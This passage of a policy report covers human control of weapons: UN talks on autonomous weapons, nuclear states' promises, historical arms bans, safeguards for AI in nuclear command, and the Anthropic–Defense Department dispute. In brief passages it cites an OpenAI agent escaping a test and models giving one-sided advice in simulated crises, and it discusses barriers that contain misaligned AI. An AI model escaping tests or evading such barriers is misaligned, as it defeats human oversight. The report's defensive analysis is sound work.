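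Fewer states signed as the documents became more specific. Politics may explain this more than the text does, since relations between Washington and its allies were also worsening. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, described governments at the third summit as facing a prisoner's dilemma, wanting responsible limits but afraid of restricting themselves while rivals did not.

### The draft text in Geneva

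Binding rules could come from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 member states. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 and decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

Most supporters of new rules favour a "two-tier" approach, which bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. The ICRC (2026) would ban weapons whose behaviour people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and weapons that target people directly. It would limit all others by type of target, duration, area and scale, and allow them only where no civilians are present. A person would have to supervise them and be able to intervene in time.

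In 2023 CCW members asked a group of governmental experts to draft "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft, defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person has set the target's parameters beforehand, or if it only damages objects. The draft would ban any such weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. For all other lethal autonomous weapons, it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

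The draft contains some answer to most of the ways in which control slips, but they are weak in places:

| Problem | Measures in the December 2025 draft | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentification | Testing in realistic simulations, training, steps against automation bias | No maximum error rate |
| Lost communications | Timely deactivation, or a mechanism for self-destruction or self-deactivation | No duty to stop when the link fails |
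| One operator, many machines | Limits on types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | No limit on how many machines one person may supervise |
| Opposing systems reacting to each other | Users must be able to anticipate and control the effects | Nothing specific on interaction with enemy systems |

Most of these measures are also worded as things states "should" do. Only the bans and the general duty to follow the law of war have stronger wording, and they largely restate existing law.

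The text became weaker in 2026. The December draft would have restricted autonomous weapons to military objects. The July version dropped this restriction and contained no ban on weapons that target people. In August the ICRC asked for both the restriction and a ban. It wanted to allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships, and not on objects that are military only because of their current use, like the bus.

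The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, removed another passage during the experts' last week. It would have barred states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, except for training and developing countermeasures. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal* (2026), an automatic transcript of the 3 September session, records his reasons. Some states refused the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. Switzerland called the remaining text a minimum basis for moving forward.

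The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Every military power in the CCW thus accepted a common description of these weapons and the need for human judgement and control. This was progress, because Russia and others had long objected that such terms lacked agreed definitions. But consensus required concessions, and a week later Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and had important paragraphs deleted.

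### Who wants what, and why

Russia sees no need for new rules on autonomous weapons. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate argued that existing law fully covers them and that no one had made a convincing case for preventive bans. He added that the weapons could reduce the harm done in war. Russia accepts human control but wants each state to choose its own methods. It also opposes moving the talks to another forum, where it might not have a veto.

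The United States prefers voluntary norms. In a 2018 paper for the same talks, it listed ways autonomy could protect civilians, such as more accurate guidance and munitions that disarm themselves if they miss. The argument has some merit, because a guided weapon that hits a tank does less damage than a barrage that hits the whole street. But it only supports autonomous weapons that better protect civilians, and the two-tier approach would still allow many of them.

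China says it supports developing rules within the CCW, under a mandate that all members accept. Its own proposals for a ban are narrow. In a 2022 paper, it called a weapon unacceptable if it is lethal, acts without any human intervention, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately and learns to go beyond what people expected of it. If a ban covered only weapons with all five features, China could sign it without giving up much, because hardly any army would want to build such a weapon.

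Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. According to the legal news service JURIST, these and other supporters believe that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Austria also argued that without common rules each government would interpret the law in its own way, and that another round of discussion without a clear aim would settle nothing. By August, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups.

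The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a serious risk of breaking the law, since the weapons would have to recognise civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would get hold of them. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) quotes an ICRC expert's moral objection that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". Better technology might weaken the legal objection but would not remove the moral one.

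Campaigners share these concerns. Nicole van Rooijen, who heads Stop Killer Robots, said that delaying a binding instrument puts civilians at risk. Armies that have bought thousands of these weapons and organised their units around them will have more reason to resist a ban.

### The November 2026 Review Conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in the week of 16 November. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the tally halfway through the meeting, counting states that were only open to negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed a mandate for binding rules. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. Negotiators spent the last night arguing over a few words and finished after four in the morning on 21 November.

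The members gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. They will decide only after the drafting is done whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, welcomed a significant step forward. A diplomat from a country that wanted a treaty told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

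Both reactions are reasonable. The experts' task has grown from drafting elements of an instrument to drafting the instrument itself. But nothing has changed since 2023 on its legal force, the question that divides the members most. A binding protocol is unlikely before the end of 2028, and even then a single objection could leave only a voluntary text after two more years of argument. By that time, jamming will probably have pushed armies much further towards autonomy.

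The ICRC has continued to press for limits. Three days after the conference ended, *ICRC president* (Spoljaric, 2026), a statement to the UN Security Council, called for limits that keep hostilities under human control, whatever the weapon or technology.

### The General Assembly and the new UN forum

Most governments want more than the CCW has delivered. In autumn 2026, 163 states supported a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). Similar resolutions received 166 votes in 2024 and 164 in 2025. Support is broad but has stopped growing, and the few states that don't support the resolutions include some of the largest arms producers.

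The UN has also opened a less demanding forum. In October 2026 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) announced the first international forum on military AI, as part of a centre it had set up that summer. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France have funded the centre, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story. UNIDIR is also preparing voluntary guidelines for companies, because their design choices help determine whether a military system is reliable and predictable.

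Robin Geiss, who heads the institute, was vague about what the forum would do but described the problem well. He said AI is entering early warning, reconnaissance and many other areas at once, and "it's quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control". A forum where rivals discuss that question could be useful even without new rules, especially because no state can study alone the danger of opposing systems reacting to each other. The funding from all five powers suggests they will at least attend, though it commits them to very little.

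Even a strong CCW protocol might not cover the automated targeting and release of nuclear weapons, because the convention deals with conventional arms. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academic experts, warns of this possible gap and wants the General Assembly to open talks on autonomy in all weapons. The Assembly decides by majority, so no single government could block such talks, but it cannot make Russia or the United States join any resulting treaty.

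## How the nuclear promises compare with the rules on autonomous weapons and with earlier weapons bans

Governments are addressing human control of nuclear and conventional weapons separately. Seven nuclear-armed states have made promises about nuclear weapons, mostly individually, while the CCW's members are drafting common rules for autonomous conventional weapons.

| | Nuclear promises | Rules on autonomous weapons |
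|---|---|---|
| What they restrict | AI deciding on nuclear use. Four states also restrict AI acting alone in the steps that inform and carry out the decision | In the draft, a ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, and conditions on the rest |
| Who has agreed | Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states | Nobody yet to new binding rules. 98 states support them or are open to negotiating them |
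| Legal force | None | The law of war already applies. The new text may become a binding protocol or a voluntary framework |
| Definitions | No agreed meaning of "human control" | A working definition of the weapons, but not of the human control they need |
| Military value given up | Very little for launch decisions, more for warning and advice | Potentially a lot, including drones that keep attacking when jammed |
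| Means of checking | None | National legal reviews of new weapons, no agreed inspections |
| Main motive | Avoiding an accidental nuclear war | Protecting civilians and human dignity |

The 98 states counted by Stop Killer Robots are about half of the UN's members, but they do not include the United States, Russia or Israel. The nuclear promises have the opposite pattern of support. States that own nuclear weapons have been willing to make these promises because they are narrow and require them to give up little. Rules on autonomous weapons, by contrast, would affect equipment that every large army is buying.

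Governments have a practical reason to treat the two kinds of weapon differently. A government can involve several people in a decision to use nuclear weapons because it may never have to make one, whereas an army at war may attack hundreds of targets a day. Su and colleagues point out that the United States requires a human in the loop for nuclear weapons but only "appropriate levels of human judgment" for conventional ones. Defenders of the looser standard say that "in the loop" wrongly suggests someone guiding a weapon from launch to impact, which is rarely possible.

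Russia's commander of land-based nuclear missiles, Sergei Karakaev, also singled out nuclear weapons in December 2024, saying their "colossal power" requires constant human attention. But he called replacing a human in the decision "currently impractical" because the technology was not yet fully studied. He could revise that judgement as AI improves.

### Whether one effort helps the other

Participants in the nuclear debate took the idea of human control largely from the talks on autonomous weapons, and they could take more. A 2024 UN report on those talks lists what operators need: enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, the ability to exercise judgement, limits on targets, time and area, and the power to change a mission or switch the system off. The nuclear promises contain nothing so specific. Some of these requirements would not apply to nuclear weapons, since nobody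 can switch off a ballistic missile in flight, but a leader who receives a warning from an AI system also needs enough information about that system.

Because the two debates share vocabulary, disputes in one can also spread to the other. Russia objects to "meaningful human control" in any agreement on military AI, so nuclear negotiators who use the phrase take on an argument about drones. Su and colleagues suggest discussing human control of nuclear weapons separately, one function at a time. A nuclear agreement would then also not have to wait for the CCW.

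In closed meetings, officials from some non-nuclear states raised a different concern, that a promise of human control might make it seem legitimate for a human to order a nuclear strike. According to Su and colleagues, this is why the sentence on nuclear weapons was dropped from the 2023 political declaration on military AI. The concern is understandable but probably exaggerated, because nuclear-armed states already claim the right to use their weapons, and a rule against launches by machines does not endorse launches by humans. Resolution 80/23 dealt with the problem by demanding human control until nuclear weapons are eliminated.

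A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons could also do harm by implying that human control matters less for other weapons. There is little sign of this so far. The United States was already arguing against binding rules on autonomous weapons in 2018, four years before its main nuclear promise.

Perry World House hopes that the momentum behind talks on military AI can revive cooperation on nuclear risks. It notes that standards and testing practices for commercial AI are already partly public, so an agreement could refer to them without exposing secret programmes. This approach is more promising for testing software than for deciding who may launch a missile, because no commercial standard covers that decision.

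### What makes restraint last

States have tried to limit weapons for centuries, and the attempts that worked share some features. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) compare cases from the medieval crossbow to cluster bombs. They judge success by whether states actually held back, and sort the causes into two groups.

The first group determines whether states want a limit. They weigh a weapon's military value against its "horribleness", which covers cruel injuries, harm to civilians and the danger of instability. Military value usually matters most. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than gas, but the states that have them keep them because no other weapon serves the same purpose.

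The second group determines whether a limit can work. States need a clear rule about what they may and may not do, and they must be able to follow it in a real war. They need some way to see whether others are complying. It also helps if only a few states have to agree.

Whether an agreement is legally binding matters little. States have broken binding treaties in wartime and kept informal understandings, such as the one between the United States and the Soviet Union not to deploy neutron bombs. According to Scharre and Lamberth, states hold back in war mainly because they fear the enemy will respond in kind.

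These conditions are easier to apply in hindsight than in advance, because once a ban has held for decades, people tend to conclude that the weapon was never much use. Yet an army that gives up gas, for example, loses a real advantage, since even the threat of gas forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which make it hard to see, breathe and shoot straight.

Political scientists who study norms put more weight on persuasion. Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) describes three stages in the life of a norm. First, campaigners persuade some governments to adopt it. Once roughly a third of states have done so, including those whose cooperation is essential, many others follow quickly, partly to protect their reputations. Finally, people take the norm so much for granted that they stop debating it.

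Neither effort fits this pattern well. The campaign on autonomous weapons has the support of far more than a third of states, but not of the essential ones. Most of the essential states have made the nuclear promises, but they did so with little campaigning and without changing anything they were known to be doing. That looks like the last stage, in which nobody thinks of breaking the rule, but it might only mean that nobody has yet had a reason to break it.

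### The nuclear taboo

The nuclear taboo is the closest existing norm. Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999) that deterrence alone cannot explain why no state has used nuclear weapons since 1945. The United States did not use them in Korea, Vietnam or the 1991 Gulf War, although North Korea, North Vietnam and Iraq had no nuclear weapons of their own. Tannenwald found that American leaders increasingly believed a civilised country does not use nuclear weapons.

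The nuclear taboo was not strong at first. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed in private that it would have to be destroyed because it got in the way of using nuclear weapons. The taboo outlasted both men, even though no treaty forbade the nuclear powers to use their weapons. Part of its strength is its simplicity. Thomas Schelling argued that enemies who cannot negotiate settle on limits that are conspicuous and simple. "No nuclear weapons" is easier to settle on than "only small ones", which invites an argument about size.

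Scholars disagree about how firmly the taboo would hold. For *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about an imagined war with Iran. More than half approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians if it avoided an invasion expected to kill 20,000 American soldiers. Leaders may be more cautious than the public, but the result suggests that the taboo could give way when keeping it would lead to visible losses.

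A rule against AI launches can draw on the same horror as the nuclear taboo and is nearly as simple, but there has been no comparable event to Hiroshima. The taboo grew out of photographs and survivors' accounts, whereas the public knows nuclear war started by machines mainly from films. Those films may be enough to make a government embarrassed to defend automated launch, but they are less likely to stop a leader who fears losing the ability to retaliate.

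### Blinding lasers: a narrow ban that held

By the early 1990s, armies seemed close to being able to field lasers that permanently blind soldiers. The CCW's members banned these weapons in 1995, before anyone had used them widely. No army is known to have adopted them since, although many could build them.

The ban on blinding lasers covers only those "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, so armies can still use lasers that dazzle temporarily. They lose little under the ban, because a dazzled soldier is also out of action for a while. Scharre and Lamberth also attribute the ban's success to its focus on a weapon's purpose, because technical details in a treaty soon go out of date when a technology is still developing.

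The 1899 declaration against poison gas banned only projectiles that spread gas. In April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand and let the wind carry the gas. The German government argued that this was legal.

A nuclear rule that mentioned only AI would have the same kind of gap, because it would not cover a fully automatic version of Perimeter built from ordinary sensors and timers. The existing promises mostly avoid this gap because they require human control, whatever technology is used. Requiring a person to decide is a better rule than banning AI, and it will still make sense when today's software is obsolete.

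### Chemical weapons: fear of an answer in kind

Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, less than 1% of the war's dead, and hardly affected the outcome. A 1925 protocol banned its use. In the Second World War the main powers held large stocks of gas, and many had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas, but they almost never used it in battle. Germany murdered people with gas in the death camps, and Japan used it against China, which could not retaliate with gas.

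The 1925 Geneva Protocol had no inspections. States held back because each side knew that using gas would bring retaliation and no decisive advantage, and because the rule "no gas" left nothing to interpret. Leaders could also keep the stocks under central control, so a lost pilot or a nervous lieutenant was unlikely to use gas without their approval. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention also banned possession and added inspections, and by 2022 states had destroyed 99% of their declared stocks. Syria still used gas after joining, mostly against people who had no protection and could not retaliate.

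*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) warns against expecting the same success with AI. Chemical weapons are unreliable and hard to control, so giving them up was fairly easy, while AI is extremely valuable to both armies and companies. Even if states stopped competing over military AI, commercial competition would keep advancing the technology. This is a strong argument against trying to hold back AI as a whole, but a weaker one against limiting a single use, since the ban on gas never required anyone to give up the chemical industry.

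The bigger difference between the ban on gas and the promises on nuclear command is that violations of the gas ban are easier to detect. Soldiers know when they have been gassed, and their own side can retaliate. A state that secretly handed its launch decision to a machine might break its promise for twenty years without a rival noticing, and the first visible sign could be a launch. The threat of retaliation in kind does little to deter a violation that rivals can't detect, and automating a second nuclear force in response would increase the danger to both sides.

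Secret biological weapons are a closer parallel. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning them while building a huge new programme, which it kept hidden into the 1990s. That convention has no inspections either. A nuclear promise has one advantage over it, because a state with no interest in automated launch has nothing to gain by cheating.

### Landmines: a popular ban without the largest powers

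The landmine campaign is the model for many opponents of autonomous weapons. Like theirs, it began in the CCW and was hindered by the consensus rule. Only 14 states supported a ban when the members met in 1995, and the following year the members adopted weaker rules that still allowed mines. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate outside the convention, and 122 of them signed the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997.

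The treaty forbids antipersonnel mines "under any circumstances" and puts the exceptions in its definitions. For example, it does not cover mines that a vehicle sets off, even if they have a device that kills anyone who tampers with them. Scharre and Lamberth think this helped because it kept the public message simple while letting states keep weapons they cared about. By 2022 the treaty had 164 members, and states had removed or destroyed more than 53 million mines. The United States never joined but promised in 2014 not to use antipersonnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula, so the stigma influenced at least one country outside the treaty.

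The military value of antipersonnel mines changed when Russia, which had not joined the Mine Ban Treaty, used them in its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia or its ally Belarus, decided in 2025 to leave the treaty, and all five were out by early 2026. The treaty allows withdrawal, so they broke no rule, but a norm that had seemed settled for a quarter of a century no longer restrained the states that felt most threatened.

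A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might restrain its members and embarrass some other states. This approach would achieve much less on nuclear AI, because it depends on the conduct of the nine states that have nuclear weapons. A hundred other governments could easily promise not to automate nuclear launch, but their promise would not bind those nine.

### Submarines and bombers: rules that broke in war

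Early submarine rules collapsed in both world wars, even though few states had large submarine fleets, a sinking was hard to hide, and governments restated the rules in 1922, 1930 and 1936.

Under the law of the sea, a warship had to warn a merchant ship before sinking it and make sure the crew was safe. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its only protection, and it had no room for the merchant ship's crew. In 1914, German submarines mostly obeyed the rules at first. But Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to treat any approaching submarine as hostile, which made obeying extremely dangerous. In 1939, Germany again ordered its captains to follow the rules, but began to relax them within weeks. The US Navy did not try to follow them against Japan and ordered unrestricted submarine warfare hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

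A requirement that officers thoroughly check every AI assessment could fail in the same way. It would be easy to obey in peacetime, but with missiles apparently ten minutes from the capital, an officer who followed it fully might use up the time the president needs to decide. Officers would then skip the check or reduce it to a click. The rule can survive only if the nuclear force can wait, so it depends as much on having submarines and mobile missiles that can survive a first strike as on its wording.

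The limits on bombing failed for another reason. In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany all told President Franklin Roosevelt that they would not bomb civilians. Germany bombed Polish cities almost at once, since Poland could barely respond. But for months Britain and Germany tried to hit only military targets in each other's territory, though their bombs often missed. On 24 August 1940 German crews lost their way at night and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and soon both sides were deliberately destroying whole districts, which neither had planned to do.

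Bombing a factory differed only in degree from bombing the houses around it, and bombers could cross the line by accident. The promise to keep "a human in the loop for all critical actions" has the same weakness, because states can shorten the list of critical actions a little in each crisis.

### What this implies for the two nuclear rules

The table applies the conditions to these cases and to two possible nuclear rules. The ratings are rough judgements, and people could reasonably dispute several of them.

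| Rule | Clear line | Military value given up | Horror | States that must agree | Can others see a violation? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blinding lasers | Yes | Low | High | Many | Yes, once used | Held |
| No gas in war | Yes | Moderate | High | Many | Yes, once used | Mostly held |
| No antipersonnel mines | Yes, with fine print | Moderate, and rising near Russia | High | Many | Mostly | Mixed |
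| Submarines must warn merchant ships | Yes, but unworkable | Very high | Fairly high | Few | Yes | Failed |
| No AI launch decisions | Mostly | Low for most states | High | Nine | Hardly | Likely to hold outside a severe crisis |
| No AI in the nuclear chain | No | High and rising | Low | Nine | Hardly | Likely to fail |

A rule against AI launch decisions does well on every criterion except verification. It is unclear whether the rule would let a leader approve a launch years ahead and have a machine carry it out, but a sentence in an agreement could settle that. Few states are involved, and each state's restraint depends less on the others' than it does with limits on missile numbers. If North Korea automated its launch decisions, the United States would have good reason to worry but no obvious need to do the same.

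The norm is weakest for a state that sees real value in breaking it, such as one that expects a surprise attack on its leaders. The Baltic states withdrew from the mine ban treaty when they felt endangered, and a nuclear power under similar threat could reason the same way. The historical cases therefore suggest that the norm would hold in ordinary times but be least reliable in the emergencies it is meant for.

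Keeping AI out of the nuclear chain altogether looks much less promising. Scharre and Lamberth compare "no AI" to a promise of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century, when nobody could have said whether a civilian train might carry troops. AI also has real benefits, especially for finding faulty sensors, and few people are horrified by a program that does this. Scharre and Lamberth also think that rivals probably could not see whether a country was keeping to a limit on AI in nuclear command, and Fujimoto and Benz note that inspectors have nothing for AI like the physical measurements that nuclear treaties rely on.

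A total ban might copy the mine treaty by putting "no AI" in its text and exempting harmless software in its definitions. But the mine treaty defined weapons that had existed for decades. A list of harmless AI written in 2026 could be wrong by 2028. Rules about particular connections, such as Kimball's proposal to keep warning algorithms physically disconnected from launch authority, would probably last longer because a connection either exists or it doesn't.

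### A promise nobody meant to break

The obvious complaint about the nuclear promises is that they change nothing. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued more generally that states keep most of their agreements largely because they sign ones that require little beyond what they would have done anyway. If so, a good record of compliance does not show that an agreement works.

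That describes the promise on launch decisions well. There is no public evidence that any of the seven governments dropped a project because of it. Critics quoted by Su and colleagues go further, saying that without benchmarks such commitments offer "little more than an illusion of safety". If governments come to believe they have dealt with AI and nuclear weapons, the promise could even do harm by drawing attention away from AI's role in warning and advice.

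Part of the reply is that promises that are easy to keep when they are made can become hard to keep later. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, where neither had much use for them. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites. Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban, but it also denied any intention of stationing nuclear weapons in space. Nobody outside the Russian government knows whether the treaty will stop the project, but it has at least given Russia a reason to deny the project and other states a text to cite.

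A promise made early can also shape what armed forces build. Scharre and Lamberth observe that it is easier to ban a weapon before an army depends on it and officers have invested their careers in it. An American officer who proposed automated launch today would have to explain why the proposal did not contradict the president's stated policy. Even an agreement that states are barely tempted to break can spare them a large loss.

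The more ambitious claim is that small promises lead to stricter ones. Scharre and Depp call the Biden–Xi statement "a valuable first step" and say that much work remains. There are precedents. The ban on cluster munitions probably owed a lot to the landmine treaty, and the ban on using gas became a ban on possessing it, though that took 68 years. The submarine rules also built on each other, but each new text repeated a requirement that captains could not meet.

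So far, the number of nuclear promises has grown more than their substance, and no government has published a list of the actions that must stay under human control. No state has yet shown that the promises can restrict its military, which it could do by ruling out even one use of AI that the military wanted.

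## Putting human control into practice and checking it

To list the actions that must stay under human control, a government would have to divide nuclear command into functions and set a rule for each. The five functions that US doctrine already distinguishes could serve as an outline. The last, force direction, means carrying out the leader's order. In the definitions Shanahan sets out, it includes orders to stop or to disable weapons.

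A government could allow AI in maintenance, set conditions for it in planning, monitoring and decision-making, and forbid it in force direction. The ban might read: "No AI system may compose, alter, authenticate or transmit a launch order." Engineers can build a network to that rule and auditors can test it, which they can't do with a promise of "human control". The ban would prevent AI from launching weapons or changing an order on its way to the crews, but not from misinforming the person who gives the order. It would also rule out AI agents that reroute damaged communications, even though they might be the only way to get an order through after an attack.

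### Barriers between software and weapons

Kimball wants the nuclear-armed states to hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. The European Leadership Network wants several layers of them, so that an AI tool cannot reach data or functions outside its authorised role. The network cites the OpenAI agent that escaped from a test in 2026. That incident shows that assurances about a model's behaviour are not enough, though it does not show that a language model could break into nuclear command.

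One physical barrier is a data diode, a link with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so data cannot flow back. Sensor data could pass through a diode to an AI system, which could analyse the data but not alter what officers see on their displays. This protects against a misaligned or subverted system as well as a faulty one. Diodes are inconvenient because staff have to carry software updates across by hand, and someone in a hurry will eventually want to bypass the diode with a temporary cable.

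Two-person rules and locks are much older. In an American missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys together, and normally a second centre must do the same. Many US weapons also have permissive action links, electronic locks that open only with a code from higher authority. These measures stop a rogue officer and would also stop an AI system that had broken into the network, as long as no software holds the codes or can turn the keys.

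Code locks do not protect against a mistaken order from a president, because the crews would find it genuine and obey. They can also prevent retaliation if an attack kills the people who hold the codes. Britain has instead accepted the risk of an unauthorized launch. Its missile submarines carry no code locks, so a captain who has lost contact with London can still fire.

### The information that reaches the leader

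In a warning channel without AI, officers would read satellite and radar data on conventional displays. This protects against errors in a model that merges the data. The state has to pay for extra lines and crews, and the crews need regular drills, because people who almost never find a discrepancy will stop looking for one.

The second channel can also cause a state to miss a real attack. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI system and the conventional crew each detect 99% of real attacks and make unrelated errors. If a warning counts only when both agree, the share of attacks that produce one is:

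0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 98%

The chance of missing an attack has doubled, from 1% to 2%. A state with missile submarines at sea can easily accept that increase, but it is a serious drawback for a state that depends on launching its silo-based missiles quickly. Such a state might prefer to let either channel raise the alarm alone, and to tell the leader when the other does not confirm it.

Limits on advisory software would address the one-sided advice that models gave in some simulated crises. A rule could allow software to calculate the effects of each option but not rank nuclear options or recommend one. Every list of options would have to include waiting, and staff would have to report how much the answers varied when they repeated a question. The rule might cause leaders to miss a good idea, and it is easy to evade, because putting an option first or describing it at greater length amounts to a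 recommendation.

To test a system against corrupted data, testers feed it false tracks, cut off some of its sensors and plant errors in its training data, then see whether the software or its operators notice. This can expose ordinary faults and openings for an attacker. The Federation of American Scientists wants the United States to adopt a formal risk assessment for AI in nuclear command that would cover invented output, exploitable software flaws, automation bias and threats to second-strike forces. Officials who favour using AI in nuclear command also count on testing. The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* quotes one who expects "robust testing, validation" and oversight to reduce the risks.

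Testers have to repeat the tests whenever the model changes, and they can try only the tricks they think of. They also need a copy of the system that is separate from the live one. NORAD's false alarm of November 1979 began when test software put a simulated attack on live screens.

### More time and repeated reviews

More time to decide helps against almost every kind of false warning. The European Leadership Network recommends de-alerting, which means making weapons slower to launch, for example by storing warheads apart from their missiles. Kimball wants states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. But missiles that cannot launch quickly are easier to destroy on the ground. If a state began to put its warheads back during a crisis, its rival might also see this as preparation to attack. De-alerting is therefore safest for states whose forces could survive a first strike whether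 or not they are on alert.

The Rome Declaration asks governments to conduct "fail-safe reviews" to make nuclear forces less vulnerable to unauthorised control or manipulation by AI. The European Leadership Network thinks each review should establish whether anyone could corrupt the data, who is responsible for what, and whether people can still interrupt automated processes. The United States has some experience with such reviews, though AI was not their main subject. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN, led one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in December 2021.

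Repeated reviews can catch gradual change, such as staff now using a tool to summarise warnings when the military approved it for sorting office documents. But the reviewers need access to some of the state's most closely held secrets, and their list of weaknesses would be valuable to any spy. A review every five years would be too slow for software that changes every few months, so a major update should trigger at least a partial review.

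### One false attack, with and without safeguards

Suppose exercise data leak into an AI system that merges satellite and radar reports, while the sensors themselves have detected nothing. A language model accurately summarizes the system's false output in a page for the president. The page lists 60 incoming missiles with high confidence and includes a recommendation to launch the land-based missiles within eight minutes.

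| Stage | Without the measures | With the measures |
|---|---|---|
| Warning crew | Sees only the merged picture, which shows an attack | Compares it with the direct satellite and radar displays, which show nothing |
| Summary | Gives a conclusion and a recommendation, but no sources | Carries an AI label, names the sensors behind each claim, notes the disagreement and recommends nothing |
| President | Has eight minutes to accept or reject the only account available | Hears that the accounts conflict, and can wait because enough weapons would survive |
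| Launch crews | Would receive a genuine order and obey it | Receive no order unless the president is convinced |

The direct displays make the biggest difference here. Limits on advice would have removed the recommendation but not the false report of an attack, and the two-person rule would have made no difference.

Different safeguards matter when the satellites themselves are at fault. If they mistake sunlight for rocket engines, as in 1983, the false launches also appear on the direct satellite display, so the crew's first check seems to confirm the AI's conclusion. The radars could show that no missiles are coming, but they would not pick up real intercontinental missiles until several minutes later, so the president's protection is being able to wait for the radars.

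In a real attack, if the checks take three minutes and staff finish them before calling the president, five of the eight minutes remain. Staff could instead call first and check during the call. The president would then lose no time, but would hear of more false alarms and might act before the checks were finished. A working rule has to settle this order before an alarm occurs.

### What national law requires

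The main US law on the subject is section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025. According to the Arms Control Association, it sets a US policy that AI should not weaken the existing principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use. "Positive" means that a person has to do something for a launch to go ahead, so having an officer watch an automatic launch, with the ability to stop it, would not be enough.

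The provision is narrower than the executive branch's promises. It covers carrying out a decision, but not the warning and advice that come before it. It also states a principle without setting a penalty or cutting off funding for systems that violate it.

In April 2023, Senator Edward Markey and three members of the House introduced a stricter bill, which would have barred federal money for any autonomous system that launched a nuclear weapon, or chose targets for one, without meaningful human control. Congress did not pass it. The John Quincy Adams Society (2025), a foreign policy group, also recommended writing "human in the loop" into federal law. The Arms Control Association's July 2026 survey lists no later US act. For the other six governments that have promised human control, it lists strategies, white papers, reports and speeches, but no statutes. North Korea has a law, but it provides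 for an automatic strike.

A binding statute would improve on a policy because a president could not drop it without Congress and rivals could read it. But it would be difficult to enforce, because the system would be secret and courts rarely intervene in how a president commands nuclear forces. Congress's best tool is probably its control of the budget, as long as its members know what they are funding.

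### The dispute over Anthropic's terms

AI companies can also set limits through their terms of sale to armed forces. In 2026 Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, disputed two such limits. Neither mentioned nuclear weapons, but the outcome affects how much suppliers can contribute to any norm on AI and weapons.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but ruled out "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to allow all lawful uses, and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete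 Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include similar language. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label.

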